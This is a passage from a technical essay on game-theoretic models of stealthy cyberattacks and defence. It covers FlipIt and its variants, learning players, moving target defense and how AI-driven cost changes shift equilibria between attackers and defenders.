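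A player with a lower move cost can earn more if the opponent's rate stays the same, but in equilibrium the opponent adjusts. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude from their graphs that such a player can earn more however the opponent plays, which does not account for this adjustment. In the last two rows, halving the defender's cost from 1 to 0.5, with the attacker's fixed at 0.2, doubles the defender's share from 10% to 20%. But the defender now rebuilds four times as often at half the cost per rebuild, so its total cost also doubles and its payoff is still zero. Its payoff stays at zero until its moves cost less than the attacker's, after which every further cut raises it.

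In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers and his co-authors recommend arranging a system so that the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. Restoring a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a shared physical one, takes a couple of minutes, whereas cleaning a physical machine means wiping it and reinstalling everything. The defender can also raise the attacker's cost by splitting a cryptographic key across several servers so that all the pieces are necessary. The attacker then has to break into every server, which multiplies its cost by the number of servers. In *Threshold FlipThem*, Leslie, Sherfield and Smart analyse the intermediate case, in which the attacker needs only a certain number of the resources.

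Lowering the defender's cost of rebuilding can reduce its payoff if there is a malicious insider. In the game that Jiao and colleagues study, the insider weighs the value of what it could steal against the cost of stealing it, and theft is more worthwhile when the defender controls the resource more of the time. Suppose the insider can take 30% of what the defender holds, and this is worthwhile only when the defender has control more than 80% of the time. The paper's formulas give a payoff of about 0.6 to a defender whose move cost is just over 40% of the attacker's. If AI then cuts the defender's move cost to a half or a third, theft becomes worthwhile and the payoff falls to between 0.50 and 0.57. The payoff returns to about 0.6 only when the move cost falls to a quarter of its original level.

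### The discouraged defender

As attacks get cheaper, a defender rebuilds more often only while its own moves cost less than the attacker's. The next table keeps k_D at 1 and lowers k_A. The last column counts the rebuilds that remove an intruder. All figures are calculated from Theorem 1.

| Attacker's move cost, k_A | Defender rebuilds every | Attacker breaks in every | Attacker's share | Intruders removed per 1,000 days |
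|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 days | 32 days | 0.125 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 days | 8 days | 0.25 | 125 |
| 1 | 2 days | 2 days | 0.50 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 4 days | 2 days | 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 10 days | 2 days | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 days | 2 days | 0.95 | 50 |

As k_A falls from 4 to 1, the defender rebuilds increasingly often. As k_A falls further below 1, the defender rebuilds less often, while the attacker's rate stays constant. A rebuild only keeps the defender in control until the next break-in, and if that time is worth less than the rebuild costs, the defender is better off not rebuilding.

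Suppose k_A falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the defender kept rebuilding every 4 days, the attacker would do best to break in about every 1.3 days. Each rebuild would then give the defender only about 0.6 days of control on average, at a cost of 1 day, so the defender would rebuild less often. With fewer rebuilds, the attacker has less reason to break in so often. The two rates are in equilibrium again when the attacker breaks in every 2 days and the defender rebuilds only every 10 days. At that point a rebuild gives the defender 1 day of control on average, which equals its cost.

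The result was different in the small patching game. Once exploits became cheap enough to be profitable against any defence, the defender rushed every installation. Rushing was worthwhile even when an attack was certain, because a patch shut the attacker out for good, whereas in FlipIt the attacker can always come back.

This makes activity a poor guide to who is winning. A defender that rebuilds every 4 days holds the server 75% of the time if k_A is 2, but only 25% of the time if k_A is 0.5. The number of intruders removed is just as ambiguous, because it peaks when the two sides' costs are equal and then falls by 90% as the attacker's share rises from 50% to 95%. A company that tracked only the intrusions it cleaned up could mistake that fall for an improvement.

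There is reason to be cautious about the exact rates, because when the attacker breaks in every 2 days, the defender's payoff is zero at any rebuild rate from none up to the attacker's own. The defender therefore has no reason to prefer rebuilding every 10 days, which is just the rate at which the attacker has no reason to change. A real security team with a fixed budget or a regulator to answer to might choose a quite different schedule.

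The discouragement itself doesn't depend on this, however. Suppose both sides move completely at random, so that each has to choose only an average rate. The defender's share is then α_D/(α_D + α_A), and the equilibrium rates work out at

α_D = k_A/(k_D + k_A)² and α_A = k_D/(k_D + k_A)²

This is another calculation, not a published theorem. Each side now has a single best rate. The attacker's share is c/(1 + c), so equal proportional cost cuts still leave it unchanged. With k_D = 1, the defender rebuilds every 4 days on average when k_A is 1, every 7 days when it is 0.2 and every 12 days when it is 0.1. The defender therefore still moves less often as the attacker's move cost falls, but the decline is more gradual than in the periodic game. Unlike in that game, the side with the higher move cost keeps a small positive payoff, and the attacker's rate keeps rising as its move cost falls instead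 of levelling off.

If spreading the cost of tools over many targets cuts the attacker's cost per break-in to a hundredth of the cost of a rebuild, the periodic formulas give the attacker control 99.5% of the time, and the defender rebuilds about once every 200 days. The formulas assume that the tools keep working after every rebuild, which is more plausible for a trick that fools employees than for an exploit of one known flaw.

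### Cheaper moves and more valuable targets

FlipIt measures costs in units of control, so k_A is the price of a break-in divided by what a day of control is worth to the attacker. Merlevede and colleagues point out that if two players pay the same price to take control, but one values it twice as highly, that player has half the move cost.

AI can change the contest without making attacks cheaper. Suppose a break-in costs $1,000 and a day on the server is worth $500 to the attacker, so that k_A, the ratio of the two, is 2. If AI cuts the price to $250, k_A falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if the price stays the same but AI lets the attacker search stolen mail so well that a day of access is worth $2,000. With k_D = 1, either change raises the attacker's share from 0.25 to 0.75, and each side moves at the same rate in both cases. But the attacker earns $250 a day in the first case and $1,000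 a day in the second. Tracking k_A therefore requires estimating the value of access as well as the price of attacks.

The same applies to the defender. A company that moves more of its business onto a server values control of it more highly, so its k_D falls and it defends the server harder. If the server's value rises by the same factor for both sides, the effect is the same as an equal cost cut: both sides move more often and their shares of control stay the same.

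*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) models a game in which the value of control depends on a third party. An attacker and an administrator compete for control of a cloud service that sends commands to a self-driving car, and the car decides whether to obey. It treats a command as risky if it differs too much from what the car's own controls would do. With move costs fixed, the attacker's share of time in control depends only on the ratio of what control is worth to each side. If the car obeys only mild commands, control is worth less to the attacker, which has the same effect as raising the attacker's move cost. But the administrator must send mild commands too, so the precaution helps only if it reduces the value of control by a larger proportion for the attacker than for the administrator.

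Their solution also covers a machine that its owner no longer cares about. If control is worth nothing to the defender and something to the attacker, the attacker breaks in once and keeps the machine.

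## Announced schedules, informed attackers and learning players

A FlipIt defender could drive the attacker away by rebuilding slightly faster than in equilibrium, but once the attacker left, the defender would have no reason to keep rebuilding. A public commitment solves this problem by removing the defender's option to stop.

### The deterrence threshold

Van Dijk and colleagues analyse this Stackelberg version in their Theorem 5. The defender announces a rebuild rate and keeps to it. The attacker learns the rate, but not the times of individual rebuilds, and then chooses the rate of break-ins that benefits it most.

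If the defender's rebuild rate α_D is above 1/(2k_A), a break-in earns less than it costs and the attacker quits. If α_D is lower, the attacker's best rate is √(α_D/(2k_A)), which rises with α_D. The defender can therefore deter the attacker by rebuilding just faster than 1/(2k_A), or rebuild more slowly and tolerate break-ins.

Deterrence gives the defender the server all the time, for a payoff just under 1 − k_D/(2k_A). If it tolerates break-ins, its share of control is √(α_D × k_A/2), and subtracting the cost of rebuilding and maximizing gives

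α_D = k_A/(8k_D²) and α_A = 1/(4k_D)

with a payoff of k_A/(8k_D). Deterrence pays more when k_A is at least (4 − √12) × k_D, or about 0.536k_D.

The next table compares the two versions of the game with k_D = 1. Its values are calculated from Theorems 1 and 5 and are not a published result. "Unannounced" means that both sides choose at the same time.

| k_A | Unannounced: rebuild every | Attacker's share | Defender's payoff | Announced: rebuild every | Attacker's share | Defender's payoff |
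|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 days | 0.25 | 0.50 | just under 4 days | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 days | 0.50 | 0 | just under 2 days | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 days | 0.65 | 0 | just under 1.4 days | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.54 | 3.7 days | 0.73 | 0 | just under 1.08 days | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.53 | 3.8 days | 0.74 | 0 | 15 days | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.90 | 0 | 40 days | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the defender rebuilds at almost the same rate whether or not it announces its schedule, so its whole gain from announcing comes from the attacker staying away. In the next three rows, the defender would earn nothing in the simultaneous game, but by announcing its schedule it can deter an attacker whose move cost is equal to or somewhat lower than the defender's.

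The outcome changes abruptly when the attacker's cost, k_A, falls by 2%, from 0.54 to 0.53. The defender goes from rebuilding about once a day to once every 15 days, and its share of control drops from 100% to about 13%. Its payoff falls only from 0.074 to 0.066, because its rebuilding costs also fall, from 93% of the server's value to less than 7%. The attacker's payoff rises from zero to 0.73.

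Below the threshold, a defender who commits rebuilds only a quarter as often as it would in the simultaneous game, because the attacker's best reply is then to break in half as often. Both sides earn more than in the simultaneous game, but the attacker holds the server for longer.

A jump that hardly affects the server's owner may matter a great deal to the people whose data is on it. If counting their losses as its own doubled the value the owner placed on control, k_D would be 0.5 and the owner would keep deterring the attacker until k_A fell to about 0.27.

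The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two players' costs, so equal speed-ups leave deterrence intact. If the defender's cost starts at k_D = 1 and the attacker's at k_A = 2, AI ends deterrence when the attacker's speed-up s_A is more than about 3.7 times the defender's speed-up s_D.

### Getting the attacker's cost wrong

The defender has to know k_A to find the right rate, and rebuilding too rarely hurts it much more than rebuilding too often. If k_A is 2 and the defender rebuilds 10% more often than necessary, its payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.725. If it rebuilds slightly too rarely, the attacker breaks in about as often as the defender rebuilds and holds the server half the time, so the defender's payoff drops to 0.25. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's cost should therefore rebuild more often than its best estimate requires.

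An announced schedule that deters attacks can stop doing so when attack costs fall. Suppose the defender announced a rebuild every 3.9 days when k_A was 2, and AI then halves k_A to 1. The attacker returns, breaking in about every 2.8 days, and the defender's share falls from 100% to 36%. A commitment the defender cannot revise, such as a patching deadline in a contract, is credible but carries this risk.

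### Attackers who know when the last rebuild happened

So far, the attacker has known how often the defender moves but not when. An attacker who holds a stolen password can learn more by trying it at intervals and noticing when it stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues model this as a last-move attacker, who learns the exact time of the defender's most recent move each time the attacker moves.

A fixed schedule fails against such an attacker, who can learn the time of one rebuild and then break in immediately after every later one. The defender holds the server almost none of the time and still pays for the rebuilds. The defender can deter this attacker only by rebuilding at a rate above 1/k_A, so that holding the server for a full interval is worth less to the attacker than a break-in costs. This is twice the rate needed to deter an attacker who cannot see the timing and so gets only half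 an interval on average.

With k_D = 1 and k_A = 2, a defender who rebuilds slightly more often than every 4 days earns 0.75 against the less informed attacker but about −0.25 against a last-move attacker. To deter the last-move attacker, the defender must rebuild slightly more often than every 2 days, and earns 0.5.

The defender can take away the attacker's advantage by making the intervals random. If it draws each waiting time from an exponential distribution, a rebuild is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. Knowing the time of the last rebuild then says nothing about the next. Theorem 6 states that the attacker's best last-move strategy against such a defender is either to break in at regular intervals, ignoring what it has learned, or not to play. Theorem 7 gives the conditions:

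- If α_D is below 1/k_A, the attacker breaks in every δ days, where δ solves e^(−α_D × δ) × (1 + α_D × δ) = 1 − α_D × k_A.
- If α_D is at least 1/k_A, the attacker quits.

If the defender rebuilds at random intervals averaging 4 days and k_A is 2, the attacker's best interval is about 6.7 days. The defender then holds the server 51% of the time, and randomizing the rebuilds raises its payoff from −0.25 to about 0.27 for the same spending.

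Randomizing the intervals between rebuilds does not lower the rate needed to drive the attacker out, which is 1/k_A for both fixed and exponential intervals. Random intervals help most when the defender cannot sustain that rate. At k_D = k_A, a defender facing a last-move attacker earns nothing with a fixed schedule and about 0.13 with exponential rebuilding.

This game also has a jump, which Theorem 8 puts at k_D = 0.854k_A. An exponential defender therefore stops deterring the attacker once k_A falls below about 1.17k_D. A calculation from the theorem shows that the defender then rebuilds about 5.5 times less often, and its share of control falls from 100% to about 30%. From the usual starting point of k_A = 2k_D, this happens once AI helps the attacker about 1.7 times as much as the defender, compared with 3.7 times when the attacker knows only the defender's rate. Tools that help an attacker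 observe the defender's moves can therefore end deterrence without lowering k_A.

Van Dijk and colleagues remark that exponential intervals also beat fixed ones against an attacker who knows only the defender's rate and distribution, as long as k_A is less than 2k_D. Their theorems contradict this over most of that range. At equal costs, Theorem 5 gives the defender 0.5 for a fixed schedule, while Theorem 8 gives 0.13 for an exponential one.

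*Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt* (Greige and Chin, 2020) describes a trade-off between making moves hard to predict and spacing them evenly. A good strategy should do both, but improving one usually harms the other. For example, exponential intervals make moves perfectly unpredictable but unevenly spaced.

The defender does better with a delayed-exponential strategy, waiting for a fixed period after each rebuild and then for a random one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that the attacker's best reply is to break in a constant interval after the fixed period ends. They found the defender's best settings by simulation. At k_A = 2k_D the payoff was 0.72, against 0.5 for purely exponential intervals, and the gains ranged from 15% to 140% across the cost ratios they tried. If a rebuild costs one day of control, the best delayed schedule at that ratio was a fixed wait of 2.4 days plus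 a random wait averaging about 1.2 days. An attacker who saw the last rebuild could not profit from breaking in, and the defender rebuilt little more often than a fixed schedule would need against an attacker who could not see the rebuilds. Van Dijk and colleagues left open which random schedule is best.

### Players that learn

The attackers above know the rate or the distribution before they start, whereas a learning program has to work them out during play. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, built a player that does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that have earned the highest rewards.

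At each discrete time step, QFlip looks up its current situation in a table of estimated values for moving and waiting, and it usually takes the action with the higher value. Sometimes it acts at random to explore. Oakley and Oprea tried describing the situation by the time since the opponent's last known move, by the time since QFlip's own last move, and by both together.

Rewarding QFlip for the control each move gains is difficult because a FlipIt player doesn't know when the opponent will next move or exactly how long the opponent had held the resource. QFlip instead receives a fixed positive reward for a move that takes the resource, a penalty equal to its move cost for a move made while it already has control, and nothing for waiting. It sets the size of the positive reward from a rough early estimate of how often the opponent moves, and drops out if the opponent moves too often to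 be worth fighting.

Oakley and Oprea proved that QFlip eventually learns to move just after each move of an opponent on a fixed schedule. The proof assumes that QFlip ignores future rewards and that the cost of a move is less than the time between the opponent's moves. In experiments with an opponent that moved every 50 steps and a move cost of 25, QFlip came close to the best possible payoff of 0.48. This took about 8,000 steps with the best settings and 64,000 with a lot of exploration.

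Those figures amount to 160 and 1,280 of the opponent's moves. If a defender rebuilds every 4 days, 160 rebuilds take about 21 months. QFlip learns only from moves in the game, so faster play would shorten this time but faster computers would not. If move costs fell tenfold for both sides, the defender would rebuild about every 10 hours and the same learning would take about two months. An equal cut does not change the equilibrium shares in FlipIt, but it gives a learner ten times as many observations per month. QFlip is also slow partly because it starts with no prior knowledge. A person who suspected a fixed schedule could work it out from the times of two consecutive rebuilds.

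Greedy, an earlier strategy from the 2013 paper, chooses each move to maximize the payoff up to the next one. Although Greedy knows the opponent's exact probability distribution in advance, QFlip's average payoff was 5% to 50% higher against fixed schedules at most move costs, because Greedy sometimes quits after its first move when it should keep playing. QFlip also did 15% better against an opponent whose intervals between moves varied evenly within a limited range. The version that tracked both times could handle any of these opponents without knowing which it faced, but it learned much more slowly, taking up to 10 million steps.

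Against an opponent that moved at exponential intervals, QFlip ended up moving at regular intervals, as Theorem 7 recommends. It learned the opponent's rate, the only thing there was to learn. A better algorithm would learn the rate sooner but would not find a better strategy, because Theorem 6 covers every strategy based on the times of past moves. This limit also applies to future AI attackers, provided that they see only those times and that the intervals are exponential. If a defender rebuilds at random times but never at weekends, for example, the intervals are not exponential, and an attacker can learn the pattern.

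Greige and Chin replaced the table with a neural network, which played the defender. It learned to match attackers with fixed periods of 10 to 100 steps and outscored attackers with exponential intervals. But like QFlip, it trained for a long time against a single opponent that never changed its strategy. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoolFlip* that a real defender has to cope with a new attacker immediately. They trained a defender against a pool of scripted attackers, with extra practice against the hardest ones.

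The game lasts 100 steps, and a player earns 1 point for each step in control of the resource and loses 2 points for taking it. The best version of the defender trained against a pool of five attackers averaged 31.1 points against those attackers. The best scripted defender averaged 13.8, and a defender trained against the same five attackers one after another averaged 23.2. Specialists, each trained against a single attacker, averaged 40. Against seven attackers not used in training, the pool-trained defender averaged 32 and the one trained in sequence averaged 14.

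Those seven attackers followed the same patterns as the training pool but at different intervals. The test therefore measures how well a defender handles a change in tempo, which is the kind of change AI would bring to a familiar attack. It provides little evidence of how a defender would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Cadet and colleagues also let players pay to check who holds the resource without taking it. When checking cost half as much as a takeover, scripted players that checked did worse than others. When checking cost much less, the best scripted strategy was to check at every step and retake the resource as soon as it was lost.

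Cheap checks could also lower the cost of deterrence. Suppose a defender announces that it will check the server just under every 2k_A days and rebuild whenever it finds an intruder. An attacker who cannot see the timing expects to keep the server for less than k_A days, so it stays away, and the defender pays only for the checks. With k_D = 1, k_A = 2 and checks at a twentieth of the price of a rebuild, deterrence costs about 1% of the server's value instead of 25%. This calculation uses the rules of FlipIt and assumes that a check never misses an intruder. AI that made detection cheap and reliable would therefore help such a defender more than AI that made rebuilding cheap.

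None of these learning experiments tested a game in which both sides learn and one has much lower move costs. QFlip faced opponents that did not adapt, and the other two projects gave both sides the same costs.

### Attackers who see everything, and limited budgets

In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) give the attacker a still better view. It sees every rebuild as it happens and always knows which machines it holds, while the defender sees nothing. There are several machines, each worth a certain amount per day. A rebuild works immediately, but an attack takes time to succeed. The model limits how many rebuilds the defender can make per day across all the machines, and how many machines the attacker can attack at once on average.

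An attacker with this view never wastes a move. Against a defender with a fixed schedule, it should either attack a machine immediately after a rebuild or leave it alone until the next one, since waiting only shortens its time in control. If the attacker makes this choice at random after each rebuild, with the same probability each time, the defender's best reply is to rebuild each machine at regular intervals. These strategies are best replies to each other even when both sides can use more complicated ones.

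This result differs from the one for a last-move attacker, against which a fixed schedule did very badly. An attacker who sees every rebuild as it happens can follow it immediately, whether or not it could predict it, so random timing no longer hides anything. The defender relies instead on the time that an attack takes, a. Each rebuild that the attacker contests gives the defender control for a days, so in equilibrium the defender never protects a machine if k_D is more than a.

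For one machine and ample budgets, the equilibrium in FlipIt's units is for the defender to rebuild every a + k_A days and the attacker to attack after a fraction k_D/a of the rebuilds, where a is the attack time in days. With k_D = 1, k_A = 2 and attacks that take 3 days, the defender rebuilds every 5 days and the attacker attacks after a third of the rebuilds, holding the machine about 13% of the time. If AI halves the attack time to 1.5 days and changes nothing else, the attacker's share rises to 38%. If attacks take less than a day, the defender gives up.

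Committing first helps the defender here as well. Announcing a rebuild interval just under a + k_A leaves the attacker no profit, and in the 3-day example it raises the defender's payoff from 0.67 to 0.8. It can also make a machine worth defending when the defender would otherwise give it up. With half-day attacks, announcing rebuilds at intervals just under 2.5 days gives the defender a payoff of 0.6. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the defender leaves such machines undefended even when moving first, but their reasoning holds only for machines that the attacker keeps attacking.

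Budgets make the outcome harder to predict, because one game can have several equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when attack times are fixed, and they sort the possible equilibria into six types, according to which budgets run out and whether attacking still earns a profit. In their two-machine example, each machine is worth 1 per day and the defender can rebuild one machine every 3 days. In one equilibrium, the defender alternates, rebuilding each machine every 6 days, and loses about 1.02 a day, including the cost of rebuilding. In another, it uses every rebuild on the first machine and abandons the second, and its loss, again including rebuilding, is about 1.13 to 1.17 a day.

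AI agents that can run many break-ins at once would give an attacker a larger attack budget, which changes what the defender protects. In an example with five machines of different values and a defender who commits first, the defender covers all five while the attacker's budget is small. As that budget grows, the defender abandons the least valuable machines and rebuilds the others more often. In one type of equilibrium, though, the attacker's payoff falls as its budget grows, because the defender has spare rebuilds and uses them.

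If the defender has no spare capacity to rebuild more often, cutting both sides' costs equally shifts control to the attacker, even in the original FlipIt game. With k_D = 1 and k_A = 2 as before, suppose the defender's staff can manage at most one rebuild every 4 days, which is the equilibrium rate. AI then cuts both costs to a tenth. The defender would like to rebuild every 10 hours but cannot. By the formula for the attacker's best reply, the attacker breaks in about every 30 hours, and its share of control rises from 25% to 84%.

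## Attacks that take time, and moving target defense

In FlipIt, an attacker takes the server the moment it moves, and in Zhang and colleagues' game, every attack takes the same known time. Real break-ins are less regular. An attacker may get a working password on the first afternoon, or try for two months and get nothing. The delay helps the defender, because an attack the defender interrupts before it succeeds does no harm. AI can shorten the delay as well as make attacks cheaper.

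### How often to reset

Suppose the defender rebuilds, or resets, the server every τ days, and the attacker starts again immediately after each reset. Attacks succeed at a constant rate of μ per day, so the average attack takes 1/μ days, and the chance that the attacker is still locked out t days after a reset is e^(−μt). Adding up that chance over the interval gives the defender (1 − e^(−μτ))/μ days of control out of every τ days, and therefore

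Attacker's share = 1 − (1 − e^(−μτ))/(μτ)

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) derives the same formula as part of a larger game. The other results in this part are calculations, not published theorems.

If the defender resets much faster than attacks succeed, the attacker's share is close to μτ/2, because the attacker gets in during a fraction μτ of the intervals and then keeps the server for half an interval on average. Resets cost k_D/τ. The defender's total loss is therefore about μτ/2 + k_D/τ, which is smallest when the two parts are equal:

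Best interval = √(2k_D/μ)

Total loss = √(2k_D × μ)

If the average attack takes 30 days (μ = 1/30) and each reset loses the defender a tenth of a day of control, the defender should reset every 2.4 days. The defender then loses about 8% of the server's value, half to intruders and half to the resets.

If AI makes attacks succeed s_A times as fast and cuts the cost of each reset by a factor of s_D, the loss grows by a factor of √(s_A/s_D) and the interval between resets shrinks by a factor of √(s_A × s_D). At s_A = 25 and s_D = 4, the defender resets every 0.24 days, or about every six hours, and loses 20%. Equal speed-ups leave the loss unchanged, as in FlipIt. An attacker lead of 6.25 to 1 multiplies the loss by only 2.5, because the defender limits the damage by resetting more often.

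The square-root approximations are accurate only while the interval is much shorter than the average attack. The exact best interval solves e^(−μτ) × (1 + μτ) = 1 − k_D × μ, which is the equation in van Dijk and colleagues' Theorem 7 with the two players' roles swapped. The table uses the exact solution, starting from the same values.

| Attacker's speed-up, s_A | Defender's speed-up, s_D | Reset every | Total loss |
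|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 days | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 hours | 8% |
| 25 | 4 | 6 hours | 20% |
| 25 | 1 | 14 hours | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 9 hours | 70% |
| 300 | 1 | never | 100% |

The defender gives up in the last row because a reset now costs as much as the average attack takes. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit for attacks of fixed length. Before that limit, the defender starts to reset less often as attacks get faster, like the discouraged defender in FlipIt, but only once a reset costs more than about half the average attack time. From these starting values, the attacker would need a lead of about 160 to 1 to reach that point.

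All of this depends on the constant rate, meaning that an attack is as likely to succeed in its first hour as in any later one. Jones and colleagues justify it by treating an attack as a series of attempts, each with the same small chance of working. That describes an attacker who sends deceptive emails until someone opens one much better than it describes an attack with many necessary steps.

Suppose instead that every attack takes exactly 30 days and each reset wipes out its progress. Resets just under 30 days apart keep the attacker out completely and cost 0.3% of the server's value. At s_A = 25 and s_D = 4, the cost is still only about 2%. The average attack takes 30 days in both versions, so the average is a poor guide to how often to reset. The chance of a quick success matters more, and AI can raise it by running many attempts at once, without making any single attempt faster.

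### Protection, detection and reaction

A defender can also check for intruders and reset only when it finds one. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) presents a game of this kind with three durations: the protection time p an attack needs to succeed, the detection time d the defender needs to recognise it, and the reaction time r the defender needs to restore a safe state. The scheme goes back to Winn Schwartau's 1999 book *Time Based Security*.

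Their example is the February 2014 hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome, which the co-pilot took over and flew to Geneva. He told ground control what he was doing, so detection was immediate. But the Swiss Air Force did not respond, because it did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays and the plane landed at 6:02.

In the game, the defender checks every t_D days and the attacker attacks every t_A days, each from a random starting point. A check that comes while an attack is still in progress finds nothing. A check after the attack has succeeded leads to a reset d + r days later. If the defender checks often enough, meaning that t_D is at most t_A − p − d − r, then

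Defender's share = 1 − (t_D/2 + d + r)/t_A

A longer protection time delays the start of the attacker's stay but does not shorten it. Whenever the attack succeeds, the next check comes half an interval later on average, followed by detection and reaction.

In one example, protection time p is 3 days, detection time d is 10 and reaction time r is 1, with an attack every 60 days and a check every 20. The defender holds the system 65% of the time. Halving detection and reaction time raises this to 74%, while doubling protection time has no effect.

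The result reverses when checks are rare. If t_D is at least t_A + p + d + r, the defender's share is (t_A/2 + p)/t_D. The attacker always gets back in well before the next check, so the defender keeps control only until the attacker's next success. With attacks every 20 days and checks every 60 days, the share is 22%. Faster detection does not help, but doubling protection time raises the share to 27%.

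Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks often should invest in detection and reaction, and one who checks rarely should invest in protection. This advice holds the attacker's schedule fixed, a strong assumption if AI shortened p. An attacker whose break-ins take three hours instead of three days gains nothing if it still attacks once every 60 days, but it will probably attack more often. At one attack every 40 days, the defender's share in the first example falls from 65% to 48%.

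The best interval between frequent checks is √(2 × t_A × the price of a check). This is the reset formula with the attacker's frequency in place of its success rate. The best frequency of checks therefore rises only with the square root of the frequency of attacks.

The equilibrium that Farhang and Grossklags find is less convincing. When a check costs 5, a reset 10 and an attack 0.5, the attacker moves every 14.9 days and the defender checks every 28.9 days. By their payoff formula, the defender's payoff is then about −0.16, so the defender would do better never to check, an option their method doesn't consider.

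They also looked for real values of the three times, in a public collection of 5,856 breach reports running up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved malware or hacking, and very few of those recorded any durations:

| Measure | Reports with an exact value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise to discovery | 150 | Mean 198 days, range 10 hours to 6 years |
| Containment | 58 | Mean 10.5 days |
| Compromise to theft of data | 5 | 2 days to 2 months |

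The figures are old and uncertain. Containment time should be measured from the compromise, but it was often shorter than discovery time for the same incident, so Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many people reported clean-up time instead. They also doubt the six-year case. Discovery time in the reports includes the wait for someone to look, so it corresponds to t_D/2 + d in the model, not d alone. Still, discovery took so much longer than clean-up that only very large errors could reverse the order, and defenders at the time had far more to gain from finding intruders sooner than from removing them faster. Five cases are too few to estimate protection time.

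### Taking knowledge away from the attacker

A reset removes the intruder but not what the intruder has learned. The second break-in is usually easier than the first, because the attacker already knows the layout of the network and which trick worked. Moving target defense changes the system so that this knowledge goes stale. Jones and colleagues sort the techniques into six types:

- Randomized secrets hide something the attacker needs to know. For example, address-space layout randomization puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory.
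- N-variant systems run several different versions of a program and take a majority vote on the output, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once.
- Scheduled renewal returns a system to a known good state at intervals, as a FlipIt defender does.
- Reserves keep some resources out of the attacker's reach long enough for the system to recover.
- Shuffling sends each request to an unpredictable member of a pool of different versions.
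- Chaff surrounds the real system with decoys.

In 2015, memory randomization was already widely used, while network address randomization was often discussed but rarely adopted. In every type of moving target defense, some piece of information gives the attacker an advantage, and the defender can take that advantage away, at least for a time.

Jones and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, built this into a game called PLADD ("Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender"), which changes FlipIt in three ways. An attack takes a random time to succeed. The attacker learns from its first success, so later attacks succeed faster. The defender has two moves, "take" and "morph", which both recover the resource. A take leaves the attacker's knowledge intact and does not interrupt an attack in progress. A morph cancels any attack in progress and returns the attacker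 to its original, slower rate, but it normally costs more.

The attacker pays a fixed cost k_A to start an attack and a running cost of b for each day it lasts. Jones and colleagues judge defenses by what it costs to make attacking unprofitable because, they argue, no serious owner would accept an equilibrium in which the defender regularly loses the system.

With takes alone, the condition for deterrence follows from one cycle of the game. The attacker starts an attack when it loses the server and gets in after 1/μ days on average. Each interval between takes has a probability of 1 − e^(−μτ) of containing the success, so the whole cycle lasts τ/(1 − e^(−μτ)) days on average. The attacker holds the server for whatever part of the cycle remains after the first 1/μ days. Attacking is unprofitable if that time is worth less than the attack cost, which means that

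τ/(1 − e^(−μτ)) < k_A + (1 + b)/μ

Jones and colleagues prove that a deterring interval exists for any distribution of attack times with a finite mean. In their example, k_A = 1, b = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, so a successful attack takes effort worth 3 days of control to the attacker on average. To deter the attacker, the defender has to take the server back every 5.5 days.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that the condition also connects two earlier results. If attacks are slow compared with the interval, the deterring interval approaches twice the cost of a successful attack, which is FlipIt's threshold for an attacker who cannot see the defender's moves. If attacks are almost instantaneous, it approaches k_A, the threshold for a last-move attacker. A fast enough attacker therefore gets the benefit of knowing the defender's timing without observing it.

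However, if attacks in the example succeed 25 times as fast but k_A, the cost of starting an attack, stays the same, the deterring interval falls less than fourfold, from 5.5 days to 1.4. If AI also cuts k_A by a factor of 25, the interval falls 25-fold, to about five hours.

### All or nothing

Jones and colleagues work through two examples with morphs, and the examples differ in only one number. In both, a take costs 1, a morph costs 3, and an experienced attacker needs 10 days on average to complete an attack. The last two columns show the defender's payoff from deterring the attacker by each method. The 0.74 is calculated from their equations.

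| First attack after a morph takes | Takes only | Morphs only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days on average | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 20 days on average | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In the first example the defender should morph every 43 days and never use a take. In the second it should take every 5.5 days and never morph. So when the attacker learns a changed system five times as fast, the defender's best policy switches from using only moving target defense to not using it at all. By the same equations, the switch happens when the first attack takes about 32 days.

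The same pattern held across the game when Jones and colleagues varied the costs and attack rates. Morphs added nothing over large ranges of these values, and where they did help, the defender usually did best to use them as aggressively as possible. Moderate use was rarely best, though the divide was less sharp when attacks cost far less than the defender's moves. The pattern also depends on the assumption that an attack's success rate is constant over time. In an example where an attack is equally likely to succeed at any time within a limited period, the best schedule alternated takes and morphs.

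When the boundary is abrupt, a moderate improvement in the attacker's ability to learn can make reconfiguration tools worthless, with little gradual decline beforehand to warn a defender who has invested heavily in them.

Jones and colleagues prove that an attacker in PLADD should start at once whenever it loses the server, if the chance of success is constant or highest early in an attack. That need not be the best choice when the length of an attack is predictable. Suppose that each attack lasts exactly three quarters of the interval between the defender's takes. An attacker who starts at once holds the server for the last quarter of every interval. One who waits a little over a quarter of an interval succeeds just after the next take and holds the server for nearly all of every second interval, which is almost twice the control with half the attacks.

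### When to switch, and to what

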